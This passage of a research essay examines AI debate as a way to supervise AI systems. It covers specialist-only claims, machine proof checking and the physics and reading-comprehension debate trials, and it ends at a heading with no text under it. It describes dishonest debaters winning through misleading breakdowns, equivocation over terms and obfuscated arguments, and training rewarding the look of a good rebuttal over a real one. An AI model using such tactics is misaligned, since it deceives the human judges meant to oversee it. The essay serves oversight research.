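A lay judge who cannot evaluate the claim at the end of a debate may still be able to find out who is right by looking for signs of which debater to trust, asking a specialist, or having a computer check the claim. The judge could also decline to give a verdict. If these methods work well enough, claims that only specialists can judge could be common and still do little harm.

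### Judging the debaters instead of the claim

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) examined a problem much like the lay judge's. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinions on the subject firm enough to decide between them. Becoming an expert first would take too long, cost too much or be beyond the novice's ability.

Goldman divides experts' statements into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the experts' field, and the novice cannot establish whether they are true. Exoteric statements are ones the novice may be able to check. Some esoteric statements use technical terms the novice has never learned. Others, such as the claim that more of the iceberg ends up below the waterline, are easy to understand, but the novice still cannot verify them. Goldman presumes that esoteric statements make up a large part of an expert's argument, though he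 did not count them.

A claim that only specialists can judge can later become one that anyone can check. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson who has seen many such predictions come true has a reason to trust the astronomers' next one without learning any astronomy.

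Track records are one of Goldman's five sources of evidence about which expert to believe. The others are the arguments the two experts give, agreement from other experts, assessments by third parties (including credentials), and signs of bias. As an example of bias, he cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

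Track records, credentials and signs of bias rarely favour either side in an AI debate, because the debaters are usually copies of the same model and training rewards both for winning. The judge therefore has to rely mainly on how the debaters argue, or ask someone else.

Goldman thinks a novice can judge experts partly by how they argue. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never rebuts those answers. The novice can't tell whether the answers are good, but can see that only one expert is giving them. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and considers it a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign of greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth replies, because coaching can produce those.

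A contradiction is another sign that a layperson can spot. A judge who knows nothing about pumps will notice if a debater gives the flow as 5 litres per second and later as 7. Lay judges in debates about computer code have relied on contradictions. But a contradiction shows only that at least one of the two statements is false. The debater may have made a mistake while defending the right answer.

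An unrefuted argument can also mislead a judge. In the water-pipe debate, nobody refuted the faulty Bernoulli argument, so a judge who took the lack of a rebuttal as a sign that it was sound would have had a reason to pick the wrong side.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that dialectical superiority helps much even between humans, because a well-prepared debater will look better than an expert who is not skilled at debating. Levy agrees that Goldman's five sources of evidence are the right ones to consider, but argues that using them well takes expertise. Laypeople can use them to extend their trust from reliable sources to new ones, but people who already trust the wrong sources will probably extend that trust just as confidently.

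An AI developer could test these signs on questions with known answers by measuring how often the debater who left an objection unanswered was wrong. The result might not last, because once judges reward debaters for answering every objection, training will produce debaters that do so whether or not they have a good reply.

### Referring the claim to a specialist

The judge could instead pass the contested leaf to a specialist. This should take the specialist less time than assessing the whole answer, because the debate has reduced the disagreement to one claim. But training may require many debates. If 20% of 100,000 debates ended in a claim only a specialist could judge, and each claim took half an hour, specialists would need 10,000 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work for one person.

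Referring only a random tenth of these claims to specialists would reduce the total to 1,000 hours, and it could still discourage lying if the penalty were large enough. Suppose the lay judge accepts every false claim that isn't referred, and each one earns the debater 1 point. A debater would then have to lose more than 9 points for each false claim a specialist catches for lying to lower their score on average.

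Half an hour may also be too little. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told the AI developer Anthropic that checking mathematics written by language models is typically "an extremely costly human-led process". Proofs by humans can be just as slow to check. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and several mathematicians began verifying it. After two months, one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair. A specialist given only the faulty step would have had much less to read, but finding that step was a large part of the work.

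Some claims belong to more than one field. If the question is whether an injury amounts to malpractice, a doctor can say what treatment was normal and a lawyer can say what standard a court would apply. The debaters could split the claim into a medical part and a legal part, but someone would still have to judge whether the medical facts meet the legal standard. According to Levy, genuine experts become unreliable when they make confident judgements outside their own field. Only someone who knows a field in detail can say how far its members should rely on another field. An outsider can learn that neuroscientists depend on the physicists who refine brain scanners, but not how much neuroscientists should defer to those physicists on a particular result.

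Specialists may also disagree. If most of them take one side, the judge might simply count heads. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this is justified. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be two specialists who both believe it. X's belief supports H to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

Learning that Y agrees multiplies the ratio by

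P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false)

If specialist X is right 80% of the time, X's belief in a claim H raises the odds on H from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a second specialist, Y, is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If Y repeats whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if Y repeats X's view only 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong.

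Ten specialists who all rely on the same textbook may provide little more evidence than one. Levy adds that scientists depend on one another so heavily, and in such different ways from field to field, that laypeople can't easily tell whether a consensus is independent enough.

Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. This is a strong objection to deferring to experts in general, but a weaker one to referring expert-only claims to specialists, who can settle them. The judge would still need to know which claims are expert-only. The philosopher Guerrero considers what a layperson should do when all the experts may be biased or have their own interests. An AI developer that paid specialists to judge its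 system could put the public in that position.

### Letting a computer check the steps

Even when specialists agree, they can miss an error for decades. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but that filling one remaining gap took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages.

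Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, working under the company's engineers and mathematicians, took 24 days to rewrite the proof in about 43.1 million lines for Lean, a proof assistant. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 reports that a key step in that argument was false and that Axiom worked with two group theorists to prove a new theorem that repaired it. If a judge had asked a specialist about this step before 2026, the specialist might well have vouched for it.

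Machine checking can also remove the need to judge thousands of intermediate claims. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. In August 2026, agents running Anthropic's model Claude produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, describes the agents' platform as "a unified tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs". This is an argument tree (strictly a graph, because one theorem can support several others) in which a computer checks every step.

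A human still has to read the statement at the top. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this one line was the only mathematics humans wrote. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements and checked one another's, which exposed several false ones early. A false intermediate statement can waste effort, but it can't make the final theorem false, because Lean lists any unproved statement that a proof relies on as an assumption.

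Fermat's Last Theorem is a very favourable case for a lay judge. Few mathematicians could check its proof by hand, but anyone who understands powers can understand the theorem's statement. A program also confirmed that the Lean version of the statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics.

The classification theorem is harder to read. Scientific American (2015) called the theorem quite simple compared with its proof, but a formal version has to define every group it lists. The list includes sixteen infinite families, known as groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptional groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) presented a formal statement without a proof, and even that required defining the exceptional groups.

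If the definition of a group of Lie type accidentally included every finite simple group, the classification theorem would be trivial, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. A layperson could not rule this out, so only an expert can judge whether the definitions are right. But a group theorist can check the definitions far more quickly than 15,000 pages of argument.

The judge must also trust the software. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug affected an operation that extracts part of a text. For a one-character extract starting far beyond the end of the text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code gave the whole original. These results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The bug was outside the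 kernel, the core of Lean that checks proofs, and a standard command revealed that the proof relied on an extra assumption about the compiler.

Claude's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent programs checked it. A layperson who knows which command to run can compare the lists of assumptions, so this part of the check is source-checkable. Specialists still wanted to look for themselves, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the code himself.

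Computers can also check claims about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The work began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. The proofs total about 600,000 lines per program, and no human has to read them.

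These proofs rule out errors in how the tested code uses memory. A library that never misused memory could pass even if it added up invoices incorrectly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only a particular model of the program and a particular specification. They believe that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty is shifting to writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. Keles (2026) warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

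*lf-lean*, from Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the software proofs, offers a partial answer. For some kinds of task, such as translation, people can write one specification generator that covers every case, so the human effort does not grow with the number of tasks. A mistake in the generator could affect every task, so it may be worth paying several specialists to examine it carefully.

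Machine checking is much less useful for claims about the world. In the caffeine review, a computer could confirm that the researcher had pooled the trial results correctly, but not that each trial had handled its dropouts properly. A formal version of the review would have to assume that the dropouts were handled properly, and a human would still need to judge that assumption.

### Leaving the debate undecided

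If no other method works, the judge can decline to choose a winner. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes a draft research agenda from Anthropic and New York University in which a trained judge considers the entire exchange instead of a single contested leaf. If neither side makes a complete and convincing case, the debate can end without a decision. This rule was meant to stop debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments, but it could also protect against claims that only experts can judge.

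The drawback of leaving debates undecided when they depend on an expert-only claim is that some questions go unanswered. Imagine 100 debates, of which 30 depend on such a claim. The judge gives the right verdict in 90% of the other 70 and in 40% of these 30. If the judge has to decide every debate, 75 verdicts are right and 25 are wrong. If the judge leaves the 30 undecided, 63 verdicts are right and 7 are wrong, which avoids 18 mistakes but gives up 12 correct answers.

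Leaving specialist claims undecided assumes that the judge can tell which claims only specialists can judge. A lay judge will confidently accept a false claim that sounds obviously true. The undecided debates will also be concentrated in specialist subjects, where people most need help supervising AI. If undecided debates earn no reward, training will give the model little guidance in those subjects.

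Debaters may also try to prevent a decision. If a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a debater with a false answer would rather draw by ending on a claim the judge can't check than lose on one the judge can. Counting unresolved claims against the debater who made them would remove this incentive. But a dishonest debater could then defeat a true answer by disputing any specialist claim that answer relies on.

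The draft agenda acknowledges that judging the entire argument will make some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve and others perhaps impossible, but it doesn't estimate how many. The experiments in the progress update don't provide an estimate either, because the judge always had to pick an answer.

Zhang and colleagues analyse a dialogue in which a person accepts a claim only if there is enough evidence for it. The person questions one language model, checks its replies, and rejects the claim if any check fails or the allotted rounds run out. Rejection because the rounds ran out means only that there were not sufficient grounds to accept the claim.

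In one example, a model outputs a conference schedule with the claim that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random, and checks it against the records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correct check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a problem, whatever else the model outputs. The probability q that a false claim passes is therefore at most 1 − 1/J.

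The organiser may also misread the records. If the probability of carrying out a check correctly is at least c, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

This allows for the worst case, in which every incorrectly performed check passes. The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each pass, and accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

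More checks catch more false claims, but each check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. The table shows this tradeoff when δ is 5% and a correct check exposes a false claim half the time, assuming the model always answers adequately.

| Chance of carrying out a check correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
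| 60% | 9 | 1% |

The actual chance of accepting a true claim could be higher, because a person can make a mistake and still accept the claim. But when checks are unreliable, a rule that keeps out false claims is no longer guaranteed to accept many true ones.

Weak checks cause a similar problem. With 200 requirements and no human errors, the organiser would need 598 random checks to reach the 5% standard, so checking the whole list would be quicker.

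The guarantee a check provides depends on knowing how often it exposes a false claim, and establishing that can take an expert. For a long calculation, a mathematician can design a random test that a layperson can carry out. It is much harder to list the requirements that a claim such as "this trial has no serious methodological flaw" must meet, or to show that the list is complete.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult science and exam questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations cannot show how reliably a lay judge would do the checks.

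## What the disputes came down to in the physics trials of 2019 and 2020

The OpenAI physics trials tested whether people who know little physics can find the right answer by judging a debate between people who know more. Barnes and colleagues ran them in the second half of 2019, and Barnes and Christiano continued the work in 2020. In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one. The debaters stood in for future AI systems.

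Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful understanding of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the cube melts into as much water as it was displacing. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, but settled on physics partly because the concepts in the puzzles are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, so these trials tested a skill gap.

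The target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide.

### Careful judges who still chose wrongly

The team first planned a statistical study. Debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and many crowdworkers would read the transcripts. The team would then compare the crowdworkers' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

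The crowdworkers hurried, so the team switched to very capable and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably, which suggests that inattention was not the only problem. Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy figure for either group.

Many of these debates never reached a definite claim, so we can't conclude that the judges knew too little physics. In one, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the iceberg had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, so they asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the debaters often repeated their most persuasive point in slightly different words.

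Dishonest debaters also gained from choosing how to approach the problem. They would break it down in the wrong way, then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only criticize the breakdown than when they presented their own case.

This may be the early failure that comes closest to a claim only specialists can judge. Much of what a physicist learns is which approach suits a problem, and a judge can't check that choice by looking up the individual claims. But the write-up does not report whether a physicist judging the same transcripts would have done better.

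After these debates, the team stopped planning comparisons with baselines and adopted the 90% target. It wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage that the experimenters and participants could feel. A high target was also quicker to test than a small statistical difference, so the team could change the rules more often.

### Rounds that end on one claim

The new rules reduced each debate to a single narrow claim. Both debaters wrote at the same time, had to make a positive case, and could attack the other's. The team hoped this symmetry would stop either side from controlling the framework or gaining from going first or last. A debater's position and supporting claims had to fit into 250 characters, and so did their objections. The judge read the earlier rounds only for context.

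A debate could also end early because the debaters had conceded every objection. Under the rules, the judge then had to assume that any conceded objection was more likely than not to be valid, and that no obvious objections remained. The team was fairly sure that this instruction was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding, so many objections will be bad.

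By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had made several more changes to the rules. Judges now decided which of two answers was better, since it can be unclear whether a claim counts as true. Debaters could also argue about whether a round's claims together supported the answer. Otherwise, an honest debater facing a misleading set of true claims would have had nothing false to attack. A "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judges and did not see the debate, explained what the original question meant.

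The team also began to screen its judges with a test, admitting only those who got full marks in critical reasoning and made at least one mistake in physics. The physics problems were much easier than those in the debates, so anyone who failed one would probably find the debates hard. However, a judge who missed a question about electricity, for example, could still know the principle that decides a debate about icebergs.

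In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to try to beat the new rules. She wanted people who knew physics well and were good at deception to argue for wrong answers against trained honest debaters. The questions were mostly harder ones from the first few sections of *Thinking Physics*, plus a few puzzles about probability and statistics. Screened judges had five minutes to assess the final round. The team expected the honest debater to win if the debater understood why their answer was good and had practised the honest strategy a little.

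### The iceberg's displacement

Narrow claims created a new problem because a claim that is clear within an argument can become ambiguous on its own, and the debaters had few characters to explain what they meant.

The best-documented case is the dishonest argument that the iceberg displaces more water when the air escapes from its bubble, so the water spills over. Suppose the iceberg contains 100 litres of ice, which weigh 92 kilograms, and a 20-litre bubble below the waterline. Water weighs one kilogram per litre and the air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces 92 litres with or without the air.

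| | Ice below the waterline | Air below the waterline | Total displacement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the air escapes | 72 litres | 20 litres | 92 litres |
| After water has replaced the air | 92 litres | 0 litres | 92 litres |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, then the volume it takes up below the waterline increases by 20 litres. But the water can spill over only if the total increases, and it stays the same. The dishonest debater used one meaning to defend the claim that the displacement increases and the other to argue that the water therefore spills over.

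Barnes and colleagues list finer ambiguities too. The displacement depends on the iceberg's weight, which could mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air. The iceberg also displaces some air. Whether a particular sentence is true could depend on any of these differences.

The honest debater could try to explain the trick. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debater says that the opponent first implied that the total displacement increases but now defends only an increase due to the ice. That explanation takes about 220 of the 250 characters allowed for objections. Explaining the trick sometimes worked, but not reliably.

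A physicist would also have had to ask which displacement the debater meant, so the dispute is weak evidence that only an expert could judge the underlying claim. Barnes and colleagues expected ambiguity to become much worse with more complex and unfamiliar concepts. If they are right, judging an ambiguous claim in a harder field could also require a specialist, because a layperson might not recognise that a term has two meanings.

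### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

The team's remedy was cross-examination. Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted the debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was impractical because nobody can foresee all the questions an opponent might ask. A conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, led to the idea of questioning a saved copy of the debater from when they made the statement.

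In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. Barnes and colleagues describe three possible results:

- If the copy usually answers "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that more ice is now under water and attacks the next step. More ice under water does not mean that the total displacement has increased.
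- If the copy usually answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air does not sink. It escapes.
- If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, shows the judge the evasive answers.

The debater can ask the same question roughly ten times and quote whichever answer they like. If the copies contradict one another, the honest debater can show this to the judge. With AI debaters, the honest side should also be able to predict the answers, because both sides are copies of the same model.

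The claims at the ends of these argument trees vary in how hard they are to judge. Almost anyone can see that escaping air does not sink. The claim about total displacement is harder, because the judge has to keep the volume of the ice separate from the volume of water pushed aside. Even after cross-examination settles what that claim means, the judge may need some physics to decide whether it is true.

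The trials used substitutes for saved copies of the debaters, since humans can't be copied. In one version, a debater who received an unexpected answer could return to the point where the opponent had first used the term and restart the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back to avoid defeat.

Another version used teams of two. A debater's partner read the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answered the question. In the 2019 design, which the researchers had not yet tested, the challengers won the whole debate if one of them could tell the partner's answer from the debater's own. A reader pointed out that a blind guess would be right half the time. A team with less than a 50% chance of winning would therefore gain from challenging even with no reason for suspicion. In the 2020 version, the partner answered the questions directly.

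Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in several practical examples. They did not compare the judges' accuracy with and without it, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### How sure the judge has to be

The 2020 update includes diagrams of several argument trees. Each point is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the questions beneath it are meant to support one of those answers. The honest trees had about 30 points each and were less than half written out. In the tree for a question called "Three bergs", Barnes and Christiano had written more than 20 points but reached a leaf in only one branch.

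Even the small disagreements at the leaves of the argument tree (at most about 100% against 96%) matter, because the debaters were allowed to give probabilities. If a claim is 98% likely to be true, the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. When the win goes to the debater whose answer looks better, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100.

Barnes and Christiano therefore wanted to score debaters by how strongly the evidence favoured one over the other. With a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. It loses about 0.09 points on average, so debaters score better by being honest about their confidence.

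The same rule makes it hard for a judge to reward justified confidence. Let p be the judge's own probability that a claim is true, h the honest debater's probability and d the dishonest debater's. On a logarithmic score, the judge should favour the honest debater when

p × ln(h / d) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − h) / (1 − d)) > 0

If the honest debater gives a true claim 99.9% and the dishonest debater gives it 96%, the judge must be more than about 98.9% sure of the claim to favour the honest debater. If the honest debater says 99.99%, the judge must be more than about 99.3% sure. Both thresholds are close to the 99% that Barnes and Christiano thought it probably unreasonable to demand. In either case, a judge who is 97% sure of the claim would favour the dishonest debater.

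Small doubts also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on 30 claims and the judge is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Since less than half of each tree was visible, the full trees would have had more than 60 points.

| Confidence in each claim | All 30 true | All 60 true |
|---|---:|---:|
| 96% | 29% | 9% |
| 99% | 74% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 94% |

These figures assume that the claims are independent and that the conclusion needs all of them. If errors tend to occur together, the probability that every claim is true is higher. With 30 claims at 99% each, it can be anywhere from 70%, if no two errors ever coincide, to 99%, if the claims are always all true or all false together. Barnes and Christiano describe the honest arguments as "relatively conjunctive", meaning that an error in any one of many places could undermine the conclusion.

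A lay judge could not be sure enough of some of these final claims, even if the judge understood every word. Someone who has read a short explanation of buoyancy may well be 97% sure of a claim about it, while a physicist who has used the principle for years may be 99.9% sure. In a long argument, that difference would mean only an expert could judge the claim. But a physicist given five minutes might also be less than 99% sure of some of the claims, and nobody measured this.

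### Errors that neither debater can find

The main finding of 2020 was that a dishonest debater could often win with an obfuscated argument, one with a faulty step that neither debater can find. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one. Barnes and Christiano give examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In these argument trees, they saw no easy way to find the error except by examining every point, and after each early division it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

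A debate examines only one path through the argument, so it will usually miss an error that the debaters cannot locate. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, 8 of them false. If the honest debater has to guess which half to examine, then which half of that half, and so on, ten guesses lead to a single step. The chance that this step is false is 8 in 1,024, or less than 1%.

Obfuscated arguments therefore fail differently from expert-only claims. The judge who examines the chosen step will probably conclude, correctly, that it is true, yet the dishonest debater still wins. A physics professor would reach the same verdict, so sending the step to a specialist would not help. With an expert-only claim, the debate identifies the right claim to examine, but the judge gets it wrong.

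The two failures can occur together. In the debate about water pipes, Barnes played both sides, so the dishonest debater knew no more than the honest one about where the Bernoulli argument went wrong. An expert in fluids might have found the error quickly. If so, a more skilled honest debater could have led the judge to the faulty step, but the judge might have needed an expert to explain what was wrong with it.

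The judge could also have reached the right answer through the perpetual-motion argument, which was simpler and perhaps more convincing. But Barnes and colleagues wanted verdicts to depend on one very small claim, because they expected that to work better in unfamiliar fields than weighing two large arguments against each other.

An honest argument can look just like an obfuscated one. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other insists must contain an error. Every step of the honest argument is true, whereas the obfuscated one has at least one false step among many true ones. The judge could tell them apart by learning whether a capable opponent would have found an error if there were one. For example, mathematicians can check a short proof that a number is not prime far more easily than they can factor the number, so if they find no mistake in the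 proof, that is good evidence that it is sound.

Sometimes only a specialist can judge whether an opponent should have found the error. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument about mechanics might look suspicious to her, because arguments from energy are generally simpler. In quantum physics, she would have "no idea what reasonable argument strategies are". A quantum physicist might know, but could find it hard to convince her.

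A reader of the 2020 update proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument at the start, so that each could quote an unsupported or contradictory passage from the other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same limitation in a protocol from 2024, in which an efficient honest debater can always win, but the debaters must spell out everything a human would need to check. They regard the physics trials as evidence that obfuscation is a practical concern, because it "emerged naturally" there. The trials support this only modestly, since Barnes acknowledged that the team judged its examples by eye.

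Newer protocols, such as the one by Li and colleagues, reject fragile arguments, and this could count against honest arguments like those in the physics trees. If a conclusion needs all 30 of its supporting claims and one is false, a random pick has a 1 in 30 chance of finding the false claim, and it takes 89 picks to raise that chance to 95%. Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to distrust an argument that relies on imprecise human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. An honest physicist would need a sturdier argument to satisfy them, such as one with several independent lines of evidence.

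### No count of who could settle the leaves

Neither write-up reports how many leaves could be settled by a layperson, by a source, or only by a physicist, or what share of verdicts were correct. The 2019 team looked for failures to repair, and changed the rules as soon as it understood what was wrong with them. This was a sensible way to improve debate, but it did not produce a stable set of debates from which to calculate a rate.

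The published trees are weak evidence of how often arguments end in claims only specialists can judge, because the researchers chose them to illustrate a point and the honest ones are unfinished. In "Three bergs", only one branch had reached a leaf. The researchers expected the honest debater to lose only one point in that tree, a claim that lacked a suitable Wikipedia quotation.

The questions were also deliberately unrepresentative. Barnes and colleagues looked for puzzles that smart and attentive judges often got wrong but debaters could reliably answer. They avoided questions that needed much formal mathematics, and questions with a simple decisive argument, which would make the debates uninteresting. These choices probably made lay judges fail more often than they would across all physics questions. Leaving out puzzles like the one about slinkies, which rest purely on observation, could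 have changed the share in either direction.

The write-ups give evidence that expert concepts were hard to convey in a few hundred characters, that careful judges with an hour to work still made mistakes, and that some leaves required more confidence than a layperson could reasonably have. They do not show how many of the mistakes a specialist would have avoided. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the obfuscated arguments to other experts to see if they could find the errors, the answer was "not systematically".

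## Trials in which debaters could quote a text the judge had not read

A judge who picks the wrong side in a physics debate may not know enough physics or may have read carelessly. Several research groups avoided this uncertainty by using debates about film reviews and short stories, which take no special training to understand. The debaters had read the text, while the judge had read none of it or had only a few minutes to look at it. Because the texts were easy to understand, a quotation was often enough to settle a dispute, and a lack of expertise could not explain the judges' mistakes.

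### Film reviews judged one step at a time

The research organisation Ought tested argument trees in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). For each tree, someone read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The same person then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second reader added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step without the rest of the tree and estimated how likely the claim was to be true, given the subclaims or quotations beneath it.

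Ought analysed 49 argument trees, 24 of them with true main claims. The trees had about four steps each, and at least four people judged each step. A tree passed only if all its steps did, whereas in a debate the judge examines only one path through the tree.

People who saw only the main claim guessed correctly on 20 of 51 claims, so they had no useful prior knowledge. With two levels of support, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Its precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was 0.91, its recall (the share of true claims it accepted) was 0.42, and its accuracy was 0.69. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

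These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. The chosen rule took roughly the lowest estimate for each step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. Two other rules Ought tried gave accuracies of 0.59 and 0.55. The precision figure is also based on only 11 accepted claims, and accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83.

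Recall was low partly because every step had to pass. Adding a second level of support didn't clearly help, since trees with one level had an accuracy of 0.65.

Ought also studied the mistakes under a more ordinary rule, which passed nine false claims. Overly complex steps contributed to eight of them, as did judges' failure to notice missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no evidence connected that pleasure to the film's politics. The second reader couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and the review contained no sentence stating that the evidence was missing.

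Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The debater defending it quoted the reviewer calling the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and did not fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

The same rule rejected 12 true claims. In six of them, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. A reader of the whole review would understand that the film is avant-garde, but a judge with two short quotations might not.

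Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they rated most false claims as more likely true than not. Ought suspected the task was not clear enough. Ought's staff had written the claims and the trees, and had looked for claims that suited two levels of support, so the results may not apply to other kinds of claim. Still, the judges struggled with small steps about a single page of ordinary prose.

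### Arguments added little when judges could skim the story

Later trials used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and to choose supporting quotations. They gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with each story.

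The paper gives a separate breakdown for about half of the questions. On these, workers with only the story were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who also had the quotations and 71.7% for those who had both the quotations and the arguments. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they had come to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them.

The two arguments did not respond to each other, which might explain why they didn't help. The same group therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). This time, they selected the better half of a group of freelance judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. When the judges had only a mild incentive to abstain if unsure, they chose the right answer 72.8% of the time with the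 opening arguments and 74.8% with the quotations alone. After the rebuttals, the figures were 72.2% and 74.8%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Parrish and colleagues found that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were also open to debate, and that the arguments for the two answers to these questions were more evenly matched. A literary scholar might have a better-informed opinion, but that would not make one answer definitely right.

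These judges could click on a quotation and read the passage around it, so they could do some of the checking that an opposing debater would otherwise do. Judges could not do this in a debate about a thousand documents or about a subject they didn't understand. The two trials therefore show that arguments add little to good quotations when the judge can search the source, but they are weak evidence about debates in which the judge has to rely on the debaters.

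### Debates about a hidden story

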